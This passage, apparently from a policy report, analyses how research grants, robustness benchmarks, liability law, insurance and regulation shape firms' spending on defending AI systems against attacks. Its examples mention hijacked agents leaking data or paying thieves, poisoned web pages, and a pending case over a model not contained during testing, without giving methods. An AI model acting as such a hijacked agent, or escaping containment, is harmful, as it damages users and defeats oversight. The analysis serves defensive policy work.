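A single company has little reason to build tools like these for everyone else, though the toolbox is a partial exception. IBM had already created it and released it free, and GARD "made it better", as the programme's manager, Bruce Draper, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The larger ambition remains unfulfilled. According to GARD's page, tests of robustness relied on simplistic measures, and the AI Forge report still calls for a replacement for ad hoc evaluation. Public money may have achieved little,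 or attackers may have moved on to language models and agents faster than anyone could build tests for them.

In Britain, most public money for research on defences goes through the UK AI Security Institute. Its largest fund, the Alignment Project, pays for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, which overlaps with defence against attackers but is mostly separate from it. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first 60 grants. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also belong to the coalition behind the fund. The Challenge Fund is smaller but more relevant to defence, because the institute lists attempts to bypass a model's safeguards among the dangers the fund should reduce. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security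 research* gives its total. A third set of grants, described in the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, is for protecting infrastructure and other systems that use AI.

| Programme | Total | Each project | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | $40m | up to $1.5m in the first round | Understanding, control and robustness |
| Alignment Project | £27m, partly from companies | £50,000 to £1m | Making AI follow human intent |
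| Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | AI security and misuse |
| Systemic safety grants | 20 seed grants | up to £200,000 | Infrastructure that relies on AI |

Government funding plans can also change. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open in the summer. By August, the institute said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. In the United States, the president's budget request for 2027 would cut the NSF from $8.8 billion to $4 billion, according to *A Wartime Budget Without an Innovation Strategy*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The request may not be enacted, but the NSF is one of the two partners that launched AI Forge. Anyone who argues that the market spends too little therefore has to compare its spending with what governments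 actually spend, and for how long.

### Why good shared tests are scarce

Tests of robustness have so many users that no single one has much reason to pay for them. Buyers compare products with them, regulators and rival developers learn from them, and researchers need them to find out whether a new defence works. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a model of this for tests of AI in general. In it, a model's score is

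true quality + bias + noise/B,

where B is the validity of the test. Bias includes anything that makes scores predictably misleading, such as training a model on the test's own questions. When B halves, the noise doubles. Suppose that one model is truly 5 points better than another, and that random error typically moves each score by 2 points. The better model then comes out ahead about 96 per cent of the time. If the test loses half its validity, that falls to 81 per cent, and if it loses three quarters, to 67 per cent.

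Validity declines as models improve, because an item helps to rank them only if some pass it and others fail. If a test has 100 attacks and 90 of them no longer fool any leading model, the ranking depends on the other ten. By the autumn, the attacks from Gray Swan's competition had nearly reached this point for some recent models. In a later part of the paper, validity next period equals

(1 − δ)B + A,

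where δ is the fraction lost and A is what new work adds. To keep B steady, A has to equal δB. A test that loses half its validity every quarter needs that much new work every quarter, so a single grant pays for a test that soon expires.

The shortfall in tests has the same cause as the shortfall in research generally. A company that produces tests captures only a fraction of their value, so it produces fewer than would be best for society. Esposito and Zhang assume that this fraction is less than one and don't estimate it, so the model gives a reason to expect too few good tests but doesn't show how many are missing.

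Testing companies can recover some of the value. Gray Swan sells tests, and it can charge for them partly because it can keep attacks secret, which also keeps them useful. But the most likely customer is the developer whose product is being tested. Esposito and Zhang argue that when scores affect sales or regulation, developers gain by steering a test towards things their own models do well. They can do this by choosing what to include, without falsifying anything. The market could therefore supply too many flattering tests and too few independent ones. Esposito and Zhang recommend that tests have secret live questions, public procedures, managers who are independent of the firms, and lasting public or semi-public funding.

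Secrecy does more harm in security testing than in exams, because a developer that learns of a new attack can repair its model. But a disclosed attack, like a leaked exam question, is spoiled for future tests, so organisers of a robustness test have to choose between keeping it useful and making products safer. Gray Swan's competition gets some of both by handing over old attacks and collecting new ones, as long as somebody keeps paying for it.

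Security tests may also not follow the pattern Esposito and Zhang expect, in which each new generation of tests costs more because only a few experts can write questions that the best models fail. On micro1, a platform that hires out professionals for AI work, the premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people who did the hardest quarter of tasks than for those who did the easiest, though micro1 benefits from the belief that such experts are scarce. But AI agents can now search for new attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues showed, so new attacks may become cheaper to find. A strong enough attacking model would then be the scarce resource, and a tester without access to one would get a misleadingly reassuring result.

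### Would public money replace private money?

The algebra gives some reason to worry that public money will replace private spending. In the earlier example, a firm that captures half of the value of research spends $25 million. If the government pays for $15 million of the same research, only another $10 million is worth funding for the firm, so the total doesn't change. If the government spends $36 million, the firm stops altogether, and total research rises by only $11 million because the other $25 million replaces what the firm would have spent. Tsoy's deployers reacted in the same way to a developer's extra training.

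That result assumes that public and private researchers do the same work. But a free test or a general theory can make a company's own research more productive, which gives the company reason to do more. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied government research spending across rich countries, largely through changes in military research budgets. They found that a 10 per cent increase in publicly funded research led, on average, to a rise of 5 to 6 per cent in private research in the same industry. AI may differ because few people can do this research, so a public grant may simply be used to hire someone away from a company.

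Grant-makers try to avoid displacement by choosing carefully. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money, but applicants have an incentive to claim this and the institute can't easily check. Joint funds such as the Alignment Project get companies to contribute openly, but a company could contribute money it would have spent on similar research anyway. Similarly, nobody knows how much IBM would have improved its toolbox without GARD.

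### Would the work be useful, and in time?

Academic researchers may also spend public money on defences that nobody can use. A university without a large model or a skilled attacking team can easily build something that works only in its own tests. AI Forge tries to prevent this by giving teams access to advanced models and computing, letting companies help choose the problems, and requiring a demonstration at the end. But these terms could also push the research too close to what companies would do themselves. Twelve months is short for work that DARPA describes as foundational, and a team that has to demonstrate something by then may avoid the riskier ideas that most need public money.

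Delay is harder to prevent. No projects were under way in August 2026, so the first year-long ones can't finish before the second half of 2027. By comparison, Anthropic replaced its first classifiers with much cheaper ones within a year. DARPA and the NSF revise their list of problems every six months to keep up. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the second version cut the list from 15 problems to nine, and those on robustness from five to two, which concern adaptive attackers and recovery after a successful attack. Poisoned training data no longer has its own heading. Such frequent revision may, however, discourage a university from building a team around a problem that could disappear before the next round.

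### Matching the money to the research

The delay matters most for fixes to a particular product, which are also the fixes where a company captures the largest share of the benefit. If one developer's assistant mishandles a certain kind of email, the developer knows first, only it can change the model, and its own customers gain most from the repair. Companies should pay for this work. A company may take too long to fix a flaw that mostly hurts strangers, but a public grant for the repair would relieve the company of a cost it ought to bear.

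Research on general methods needs both private and public money. A developer with millions of users can justify spending years on, for example, a classifier that costs less to run, and it has the models to work with. Public money is more likely to make a difference where a defence has few buyers or a distant payoff, such as designing groups of agents that keep working after an attacker takes over some of them. It will achieve more if companies provide access to their models and if funders find out what companies are already doing before choosing projects.

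The case for public or pooled money is stronger for shared tests, because the developers best able to pay have an interest in the results. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* calls for common tests and testing environments across countries, which would also spread the cost. These tests need lasting funding, so a 12-month project is a poor fit unless someone has agreed to maintain the test afterwards.

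Negative results are easy to overlook because they produce nothing to sell, though companies do pay for some of them. The developers whose staff worked on Nasr and colleagues' tests learned which published defences to avoid, and gave up little competitive advantage by sharing the results. A developer has much less reason to announce that a defence in its own product has failed, or that an approach it tried in private didn't work. If ten developers each spend $2 million on the same failed approach, a report from the first could have saved its nine rivals $18 million, but the first would have received none of the savings. A public funder can make such reports a condition of its grants. Requiring only an open-source licence won't be enough, because a team whose idea failed may have no code that anyone wants.

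## Can liability and insurance make firms count other people's losses?

A public grant can pay for a better defence but doesn't give a firm any more reason to install it, whereas having to pay damages might. If a court made the appliance maker from the first section pay the $60 million that a breach costs outsiders, the company's cheapest option would be to spend $3 million on defence, the best amount for society, rather than $1 million.

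### With and without fault

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires $3 million of defence, a company that spends that much owes no damages, and its total expected costs are $4 million. If it spends only $1 million, its total expected costs are $9 million, including $6 million in damages. The company therefore spends $3 million under either rule, but under the fault rule outsiders bear their remaining expected loss of $3 million.

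Judges may set the standard wrongly, though. If they required $2 million, the company would spend $2 million. If they required $6 million, it would spend that too, although the last $3 million would prevent only $1.7 million of losses. If they required $7 million, it would do better to ignore the standard, spend $3 million and pay any damages. Strict liability is easier for judges to apply because they only have to measure the harm.

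A fault rule also does less than strict liability to limit how widely firms deploy AI. In Choi's example, the firm deploys 6 units without liability, while the planner would deploy 4. If a court required the planner's level of defence for each unit, a firm that met the standard wouldn't pay outsiders for the breaches that still happened, so it would deploy about 5.7 units. Strict liability would bring deployment down to 4. Under the fault rule, outsiders would expect to lose 9.4, compared with 15 without liability and 6.7 under the planner.

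Borrellas and Unceta make fault-based liability the default in *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications*, with two exceptions that draw on a 2019 report by an EU expert group. Normally the victim has to prove both fault and cause. Under the first exception, a court may ease that burden if the system is too complex for the victim to prove her case at a reasonable cost, if the model has already done damage in a similar situation, or if it very probably contributed to the harm. The second exception applies strict liability to systems that operate in public and can typically cause significant harm, such as self-driving cars.

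Borrellas and Unceta reject strict liability as a general rule because firms would sometimes pay for harm they hadn't caused, which would raise prices and slow adoption. Making firms disprove causation in every case is easier to justify, since firms know their own models best. But Borrellas and Unceta expect that firms would then spend too much on making models explainable, and that users would take less care.

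They designed this scheme for opaque models and recommend no new policy for attacks. But a pedestrian hit by a car that misread a tampered sign faces the same problem of proof, so for people like her the market argument depends on the law, and probably on the reforms too. The scheme would also keep trade secrets confidential, even during audits, so that attackers can't exploit them, but a victim may need the same information to win her case.

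### Why victims recover less than they lose

In practice, the company will expect to pay only part of the $60 million. The table shows what the company would do under strict liability. The last column gives the reduction in total costs as a percentage of the largest possible reduction.

| Share of outsiders' loss the company expects to pay | Spending on defence | Chance of a breach | Share of possible saving |
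|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0m | 10% | 0% |
| A fifth | $1.5m | 7.9% | 57% |
| A third | $1.8m | 7.1% | 76% |
| Half | $2.2m | 6.3% | 89% |
| All | $3.0m | 5% | 100% |

Imperfect courts can therefore do a lot of good, at least on this curve. Several things push the share down, however.

The person most to blame for an attack is the attacker, who is usually anonymous, abroad or penniless. If a court divides damages according to blame and assigns 80 per cent to the attacker, the company whose system was attacked pays 20 per cent, and the victims usually cannot collect the rest. A court may also decide that the crime, not the company's weak security, caused the harm, in which case the company pays nothing.

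Proof is a separate obstacle. The victim has to notice the attack, trace it to a particular model and, under a fault rule, show that proper care would have prevented it. Suppose a company spent $1 million on security when the court required $3 million, and the extra money would have cut the chance of a breach from 10 to 5 per cent. Proper care would then have prevented only half of the breaches, so no victim could show that it would more likely than not have prevented hers, and the company could be careless for years without losing a case.

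Contracts can also move losses away from the firm that could prevent them. JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French report on agents and liability. Such terms may do no harm between two firms that understand the risk. Borrellas and Unceta expect manufacturers to divide the cost in advance according to how well each component should perform, and in Tsoy's model, moving liability between developer and deployer changed only the fees. A household that accepts standard terms is in a weaker position because it can neither judge the risk nor negotiate.

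Small losses often produce no claims. When the travel company's assistant leaked the details of 1,000 customers, each lost $200, which is less than a lawyer would charge to write a letter. If 50 of them claimed, the company would pay $10,000 for $200,000 of harm. Joint lawsuits help. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that every EU country must now maintain a procedure for collective consumer claims.

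### A loss ten times the firm's assets

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a start-up has assets of $10 million, and a successful attack on its AI agent would cost strangers $100 million. The chance of such an attack is again 0.2/(1 + z), with z in millions of dollars.

A firm that could pay the full $100 million would minimise z + 20/(1 + z), so it would spend √20 − 1, or about $3.5 million, and accept a 4.5 per cent chance of an attack. The start-up can lose only its $10 million, so it minimises z + 2/(1 + z) and spends √2 − 1, or about $0.4 million, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of an attack. If an attack happens, the victims recover a tenth of their losses.

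A fault rule doesn't help here, because meeting a $3.5 million standard would cost the start-up more than the roughly $1.8 million, including expected damages, that it would cost to ignore it. But a firm with $30 million would comply, because compliance frees it from damages altogether. Under strict liability, the same firm would spend only $1.4 million on security. This is one reason to make fault the default, as long as judges can set the standard.

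### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

If a deployer can't pay, victims may want to sue the developer, which usually has more money. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines how the choice of whom to hold liable affects each side's behaviour. It models AI errors, not attacks. An expert, such as a doctor, asks an AI whether to take a risky step that could harm a third party. With probability p the AI's information is reliable, and otherwise its advice is a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes some of the errors. The developer can invest in raising p, but the expert can't see how much it invests.

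If the expert using the AI is liable, she checks its advice as much as is best for everyone, but the developer invests nothing in improving the AI, because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody sees. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert may follow the advice without checking it, since the developer will pay for any harm. If she cares a lot about her reputation, she may instead avoid a useful AI altogether.

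Making the expert liable can therefore be better only when it leads to worthwhile checking. With the values in De Chiara and colleagues' main illustration, expert liability is better if the technology's initial p is between about 0.14 and 0.65. Above 0.65, developer liability is better because checking matters less as the AI improves. Below 0.14, nobody uses the AI under either rule.

Attacks differ from errors in ways that support both developer and deployer liability. An attacker can design an input to pass the user's checks, which makes checking less valuable and strengthens the case for developer liability. But a deployer can also restrict what an agent can do, which is often the cheapest defence, and it has more reason to do so if it has to pay for the losses. Published test results also matter, because they can help others observe the developer's investment. If everyone could observe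 it, making the expert liable would produce the best outcome in the model, because she would pay more for a safer AI.

### When compensation is not enough

So far, the right payment has been equal to the harm. de Cornière and Taylor show that this fails when firms underinvest in order to keep prices high. In their model a regulator fines a firm f for each successful attack and gives each of its customers compensation g. For firms that charge prices, the best fine is

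f = [2Δ − gμ + L(3 + μ)]/4,

where Δ is the firm's own loss, L each customer's loss and μ the share of customers who are aware of security. Each firm serves half the market, so its customers together lose L/2.

In the earlier example, Δ and L equal 1 and half of the customers are aware. The best fine is then 1.375 without compensation, almost three times the customers' total loss of 0.5, and 1.25 with full compensation. If a court ordered compensation alone, protection would rise from 0.37 to 0.5, still below the best level of 0.6.

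Firms funded by advertising choose the right level of security if they must compensate customers for their full loss. Fully compensated customers no longer care which firm is safer, so firms stop overspending on security to compete for them. The best fine never exceeds the customers' loss, and it may have to be smaller than the loss if customers receive little compensation. Where firms already overinvest in security, a fine without compensation would make them overinvest more.

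Customers can also protect themselves, for example by encrypting their files, and they take fewer precautions when a fine makes the firm safer. De Cornière and Taylor find that if most customers are aware of security, a fine can therefore increase the total damage from attacks. Counting strangers' losses as well would raise the appropriate fine for both kinds of firm.

### The new European rules

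The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which now include software. It will cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take security requirements into account.

Several provisions deal with the obstacles described above:

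- **Attackers.** A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The explanatory recitals, in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability.
- **Late repairs.** A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable if a missing security update makes the product unsafe. Users who negligently fail to install an update may receive less.
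- **Proof.** Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity.
- **Contracts.** No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If a faulty component made the product defective, she can claim from the maker of either.

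It is less clear when a vulnerable model counts as defective. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, which is well known in the field. But since no current safeguard stops every attack, a developer could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect one that does. A better product on the market doesn't by itself make the others defective, so a low ranking in a robustness test wouldn't be enough to prove a defect.

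The Directive also covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the destruction of personal data. Only individuals can claim compensation.

| Attack | Loss | Claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A car misreads a tampered sign and hits a pedestrian | Injury | Yes, if the car is defective |
| A hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs | Destroyed data | Yes, unless they can restore them at no cost |
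| A hijacked assistant sends passport details to a stranger | Privacy | No |
| A hijacked agent pays a customer's money to a thief | Money | No |
| Attackers use a coding agent to break into a company | The company's costs | No |

The Directive therefore does most for accidents involving physical products and little for the thefts and leaks that make up much of the evidence on attacks so far. Victims can still use other laws, such as data protection law for the passport details. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims when a liable firm is insolvent, but these would not give the firm any more reason to take care.

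Implementation is uneven. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Ireland had not yet published a draft law. The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. De Chiara and colleagues note that it would have introduced a presumption of fault against AI operators for a broad range of damage. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir discusses the resulting gaps with one of the politicians who want new legislation. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that members of the European Parliament are divided.

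Italy has gone ahead alone with rules that, since 30 September, let anyone harmed by an AI system there obtain evidence from the other side and benefit from a presumption of causation, which the defendant can rebut, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

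### California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is much narrower. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

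This matters for attacks because a firm whose model has been hijacked can blame the attacker instead of the AI, and AB 316 does not bar that argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, lists adversarial inputs among the causes of critical errors, so legislators knew about the danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability and blame to autonomous systems, and the final law leaves judges to resolve this.

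No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on who pays when an attacker fools or hijacks an AI system. The best-known pending case, LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI, concerns a failure to contain a model during testing. Until courts decide cases about attacks, firms can only guess how much of other people's losses they will have to pay for.

### What an insurer adds

A firm that fears damages can buy insurance, which could preserve or destroy its incentive to take care. Suppose the appliance maker is strictly liable and insures against the $60 million. If the insurer can see how well the company defends itself, a fair premium is $6 million when the company spends $1 million on defence and $3 million when it spends $3 million. Spending the extra $2 million on defence therefore saves the company $3 million in premiums. If the insurer can't see the difference and charges everyone the same, the company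 goes back to spending $1 million, as it would if it had no liability.

Insurers therefore inspect their customers, require particular controls, and make the firm bear part of each loss. If the appliance maker had to pay the first $20 million of any claim, it would spend $1.8 million even with a flat premium. Insurance can also help with firms that have few assets, because the insurer pays the victims and charges the firm for the full risk. But the $10 million start-up has little reason to buy $100 million of cover voluntarily, since most of it would protect other people. According to Mondaq, a victim in Italy can now claim directly from a firm's liability insurer.

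Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the firm, which gives it a good incentive to prevent harm if it can pay, but victims won't be fully compensated if it can't.

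Other insurers sell cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than expected. Coalition, the cyber insurer that employs Daniel Woods, extended its policies in 2024 to security failures caused by AI. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has combined insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes outside testing of their resistance to attack. That would give a deployer a financial reason to pass the test, provided the test is good.

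### Why insurers are cautious

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $50,000, so it expects to pay $500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, claims will almost never exceed $1 million in a year. If all the deployers use the same model and one flaw hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $50 million in a bad one.

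The insurer needs enough capital to cover the bad year. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for tying up their money, $50 million of capital costs $2.5 million a year, so each deployer's premium rises from about $550 to $3,000 for the same average loss. Many deployers would go without cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once.

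Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. An insurer that covered 300 firms for a year without a claim couldn't rule out an annual risk of 1 per cent. To show reliably that a control halves that risk, it would need about 4,700 firms with the control and as many without. By the time it had collected the data, its customers would probably be using different models and facing different attacks.

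An insurer could use robustness tests instead of past claims, but the scores depend heavily on the attacker and soon go out of date. An AI agent's permissions are easier to inspect. An insurer can check whether the agent can send money without approval, and refuse cover if it can, without knowing exactly how often an attacker could fool the model.

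## When do regulation or subsidies do better than the market?

A regulator can require every firm to make its AI agents get approval before sending money, and doesn't have to wait for an attack to do so. An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that doesn't meet this condition, but the firm can go without insurance. Regulation matters most for firms that couldn't pay damages. The start-up from the previous section, which has $10 million in assets and could do strangers $100 million of harm, spends about $0.4 million on defence. If inspectors made it spend $3.5 million, the amount that minimises total expected costs, those costs would fall from about $14.6 million to $7.9 million.

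Officials don't risk their own money, and they often know less about a system than its developer does. So how well a rule works depends partly on how much officials need to know to write and enforce it.

### What officials need to know

A minimum standard makes firms protect outsiders even if they wouldn't choose to, and it can help without being set at exactly the ideal level. For the appliance maker, the ideal standard of $3 million would cut total costs by $2 million, but any standard between $1 million and $7 million is better than none. A regulator could therefore require half or twice the ideal amount and still reduce total costs.

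Officials also have to know which companies to cover. Suppose another company has the same $20 million at stake but can't harm outsiders. Its own choice of $1 million is already right, and a $3 million standard would raise its total costs from $3 million to $4 million. A standard covering both kinds of company gains $2 million for each one that endangers outsiders and wastes $1 million for each one that doesn't, so it is worth having only if more than a third of the companies endanger outsiders.

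The regulator has to decide what counts as compliance. Requiring particular measures makes inspection easy, but officials may pick the wrong ones. For example, a law that required robust models would make firms buy them even where a cheap sign-up rule had already removed most of the risk. Officials could instead set a maximum attack success rate and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it, but officials would have to measure that rate reliably. Limits on what an agent may do without approval are probably the easiest standards to get right, since inspectors could check them as easily as insurers can.

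Mandatory disclosure and incident reporting address a different failure, which is that buyers and victims don't know what happened. Officials need to know which facts people can use and whether firms are reporting them, but they don't need to know the best defence. Suppose better monitoring would save a firm $1 million by catching a breach early, but reporting the breach would cost it $3 million in sales. The firm is then better off not improving its monitoring, so a reporting rule may need a second rule that makes firms keep records and check them.

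Outside audits can help when sellers' own tests are unreliable. But officials have to know who is competent to audit a model and stop firms from choosing a lenient auditor, as vendors could under the Common Criteria. The European Commission is still asking experts to help define how qualified and independent the evaluators of advanced AI models should be.

Government purchasing rules require less knowledge, because an agency that buys a model only has to decide what it needs for itself. Other customers may benefit too. Suppose that hardening a model costs $10 million and ordinary buyers would pay nothing extra for it because they can't judge security. If a government contract worth $12 million in profit depends on the hardening, the developer will do it, and every other customer gets a safer model at no extra charge. Other customers benefit only if the developer sells everyone the same version,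 and the rules have no effect on firms that don't sell to governments.

Officials setting a subsidy need to know what firms would have done anyway. To get the appliance maker to spend $3 million, a government would have to pay 75 per cent of its costs, or $2.25 million. If officials knew that the company would spend the first $1 million regardless, they could pay 75 per cent of only the remaining $2 million, or $1.5 million.

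A subsidy also makes AI cheaper to deploy. In the example from Choi's model, the firm bought one unit of security for each unit of AI, while the planner bought two. A government could get the firm to buy two either by requiring it to or by paying five ninths of its security costs. The table compares the results, and the last column counts the cost to taxpayers.

| Policy | Deployment | Security spending | Outsiders' expected loss | Net benefit to everyone |
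|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Subsidy | 6.8 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Required security | 5.7 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Planner's choice | 4 | 8 | 6.7 | 8 |

Regulation and subsidies make each unit of AI equally safe, but the subsidised firm deploys more of it. Subsidies are more useful for work that no firm would pay for alone, such as a $3 million cleanup of poisoned web pages that would save ten developers $1 million each. The same reasoning applies to public research grants.

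### How a weak rule can make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulation can go wrong when it covers the firms that put AI in front of the public but not the developers of general-purpose models. In the paper's simplest model, a developer brings a model up to some level of safety, and then a deployer can raise it further. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety, and the two firms split that revenue in proportions they agree in advance.

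Suppose the developer and deployer share the revenue equally. The deployer gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so it stops after adding 0.25, when more safety would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. It adds this amount however much the developer added. If the developer did nothing, the product would end up with a safety level of 0.25, so the developer has a reason to contribute. It also adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5.

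A regulator now requires deployers to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 that products already reach. The developer realises that if it spends nothing on safety, the deployer will have to supply all 0.49 by itself and will still make a tiny profit. So the developer stops spending. It loses 0.005 in revenue because the product is slightly less safe, but saves the 0.0625 it was spending. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the deployer loses nearly all of its profit.

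| Required safety level | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the firms split the revenue equally, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and the lowest of these reduces safety by a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer is better off carrying on as before. Above 0.5, safety rises to the required level, although the developer does only just enough to keep the deployer from giving up. In the paper's own version of the 0.49 case, the firms renegotiate their shares to increase their combined profit. The developer then adds almost as much safety as before and takes about 88 per cent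 of the revenue, but the product's safety still ends up at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the deployer will backfire under any split that gives both firms some revenue.

Both firms would welcome the rule in the last row. It requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1, which doubles safety and raises each firm's profit by a third. Without the rule, each firm adds less because it pays the full cost of what it adds but gets only half the revenue. The firms could promise to add 0.5 each, but once the developer had done so, the deployer could raise its profit from 0.25 to 0.313 by adding only 0.25. That would leave the developer with a profit of 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. A rule makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms call for regulation. An enforceable contract might do the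 same if a court could check how much work each side had done.

In a fuller version, the firms also invest in the product's performance. In one example with three deployers, a safety requirement for deployers alone makes two of the three products less safe. Adding a requirement for the developer prevents this without reducing performance. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 combinations of rules and revenue shares, and those that gave the most safety and performance together had rules for both parties. That result is less likely to hold if making a product safer also makes its performance more expensive to improve, as when robust training reduces accuracy. When the researchers made it more expensive to invest in both qualities at once, the firms generally invested less.

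The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that a regulator can measure it exactly, but neither assumption is reliable for resistance to attack. It also leaves out harm to outsiders. Regulation doesn't backfire this way in Tsoy's model, where the firms settle fees only after the developer has invested. Still, the backfiring result shows that officials need to know what firms already do, because a requirement just below current practice can be worse than none.

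### What rules can cost

Standards can go out of date while legislators and committees are still writing them. The EU's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, entered into force in August 2024, but its security requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 15 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) lists poisoned data, poisoned components and inputs designed to cause mistakes as threats. It doesn't name prompt injection, which has since become a leading concern for AI agents. It also includes a general duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's use or outputs, which seems broad enough to cover prompt injection. Such general wording lasts longer but gives firms less guidance.

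Compliance can also displace security work. Suppose the appliance maker's security department has a fixed budget of $1 million, and a new rule requires it to spend half on documents. The chance of a breach rises from 10 to 13.3 per cent, and outsiders' expected loss rises from $6 million to $8 million. If the company could expand the budget, it would still spend $1 million on defence, and the documents would waste $500,000 without making anyone less safe. The damage is therefore greatest where firms can't quickly hire more skilled staff.

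Large firms can bear such costs more easily. If documenting a system costs $500,000 regardless of its sales, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm that earns $5 million a year and 0.05 per cent for one that earns $1 billion. Small competitors may leave the market, which would leave customers with fewer alternatives if they are unhappy with a product's security. Rules can also delay useful systems. If a fraud filter would prevent $1 million of losses a month, a six-month review costs $6 million, so the review must prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile.

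The EU has already run into some of these problems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparations in member states made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The regulation also extends help for small firms to somewhat larger ones. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes mostly cosmetic. She argues that the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

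The EU AI Act's transition rules may give firms a reason to launch high-risk systems early and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make them more secure. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems that public authorities use.

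### Evidence from breach-notification laws

The best evidence on an older security rule comes from US state laws, passed in the 2000s, that required firms to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. These laws might reduce identity theft in two ways. People who know about a breach can protect themselves, and firms may spend more on security to avoid announcing one. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier says the second effect reduces externalities because firms face more of the true cost of a breach.

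US states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could study how identity theft changed when a state passed one. Their paper, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), uses data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) reports that adopting a law reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 per cent between 2002 and 2009.

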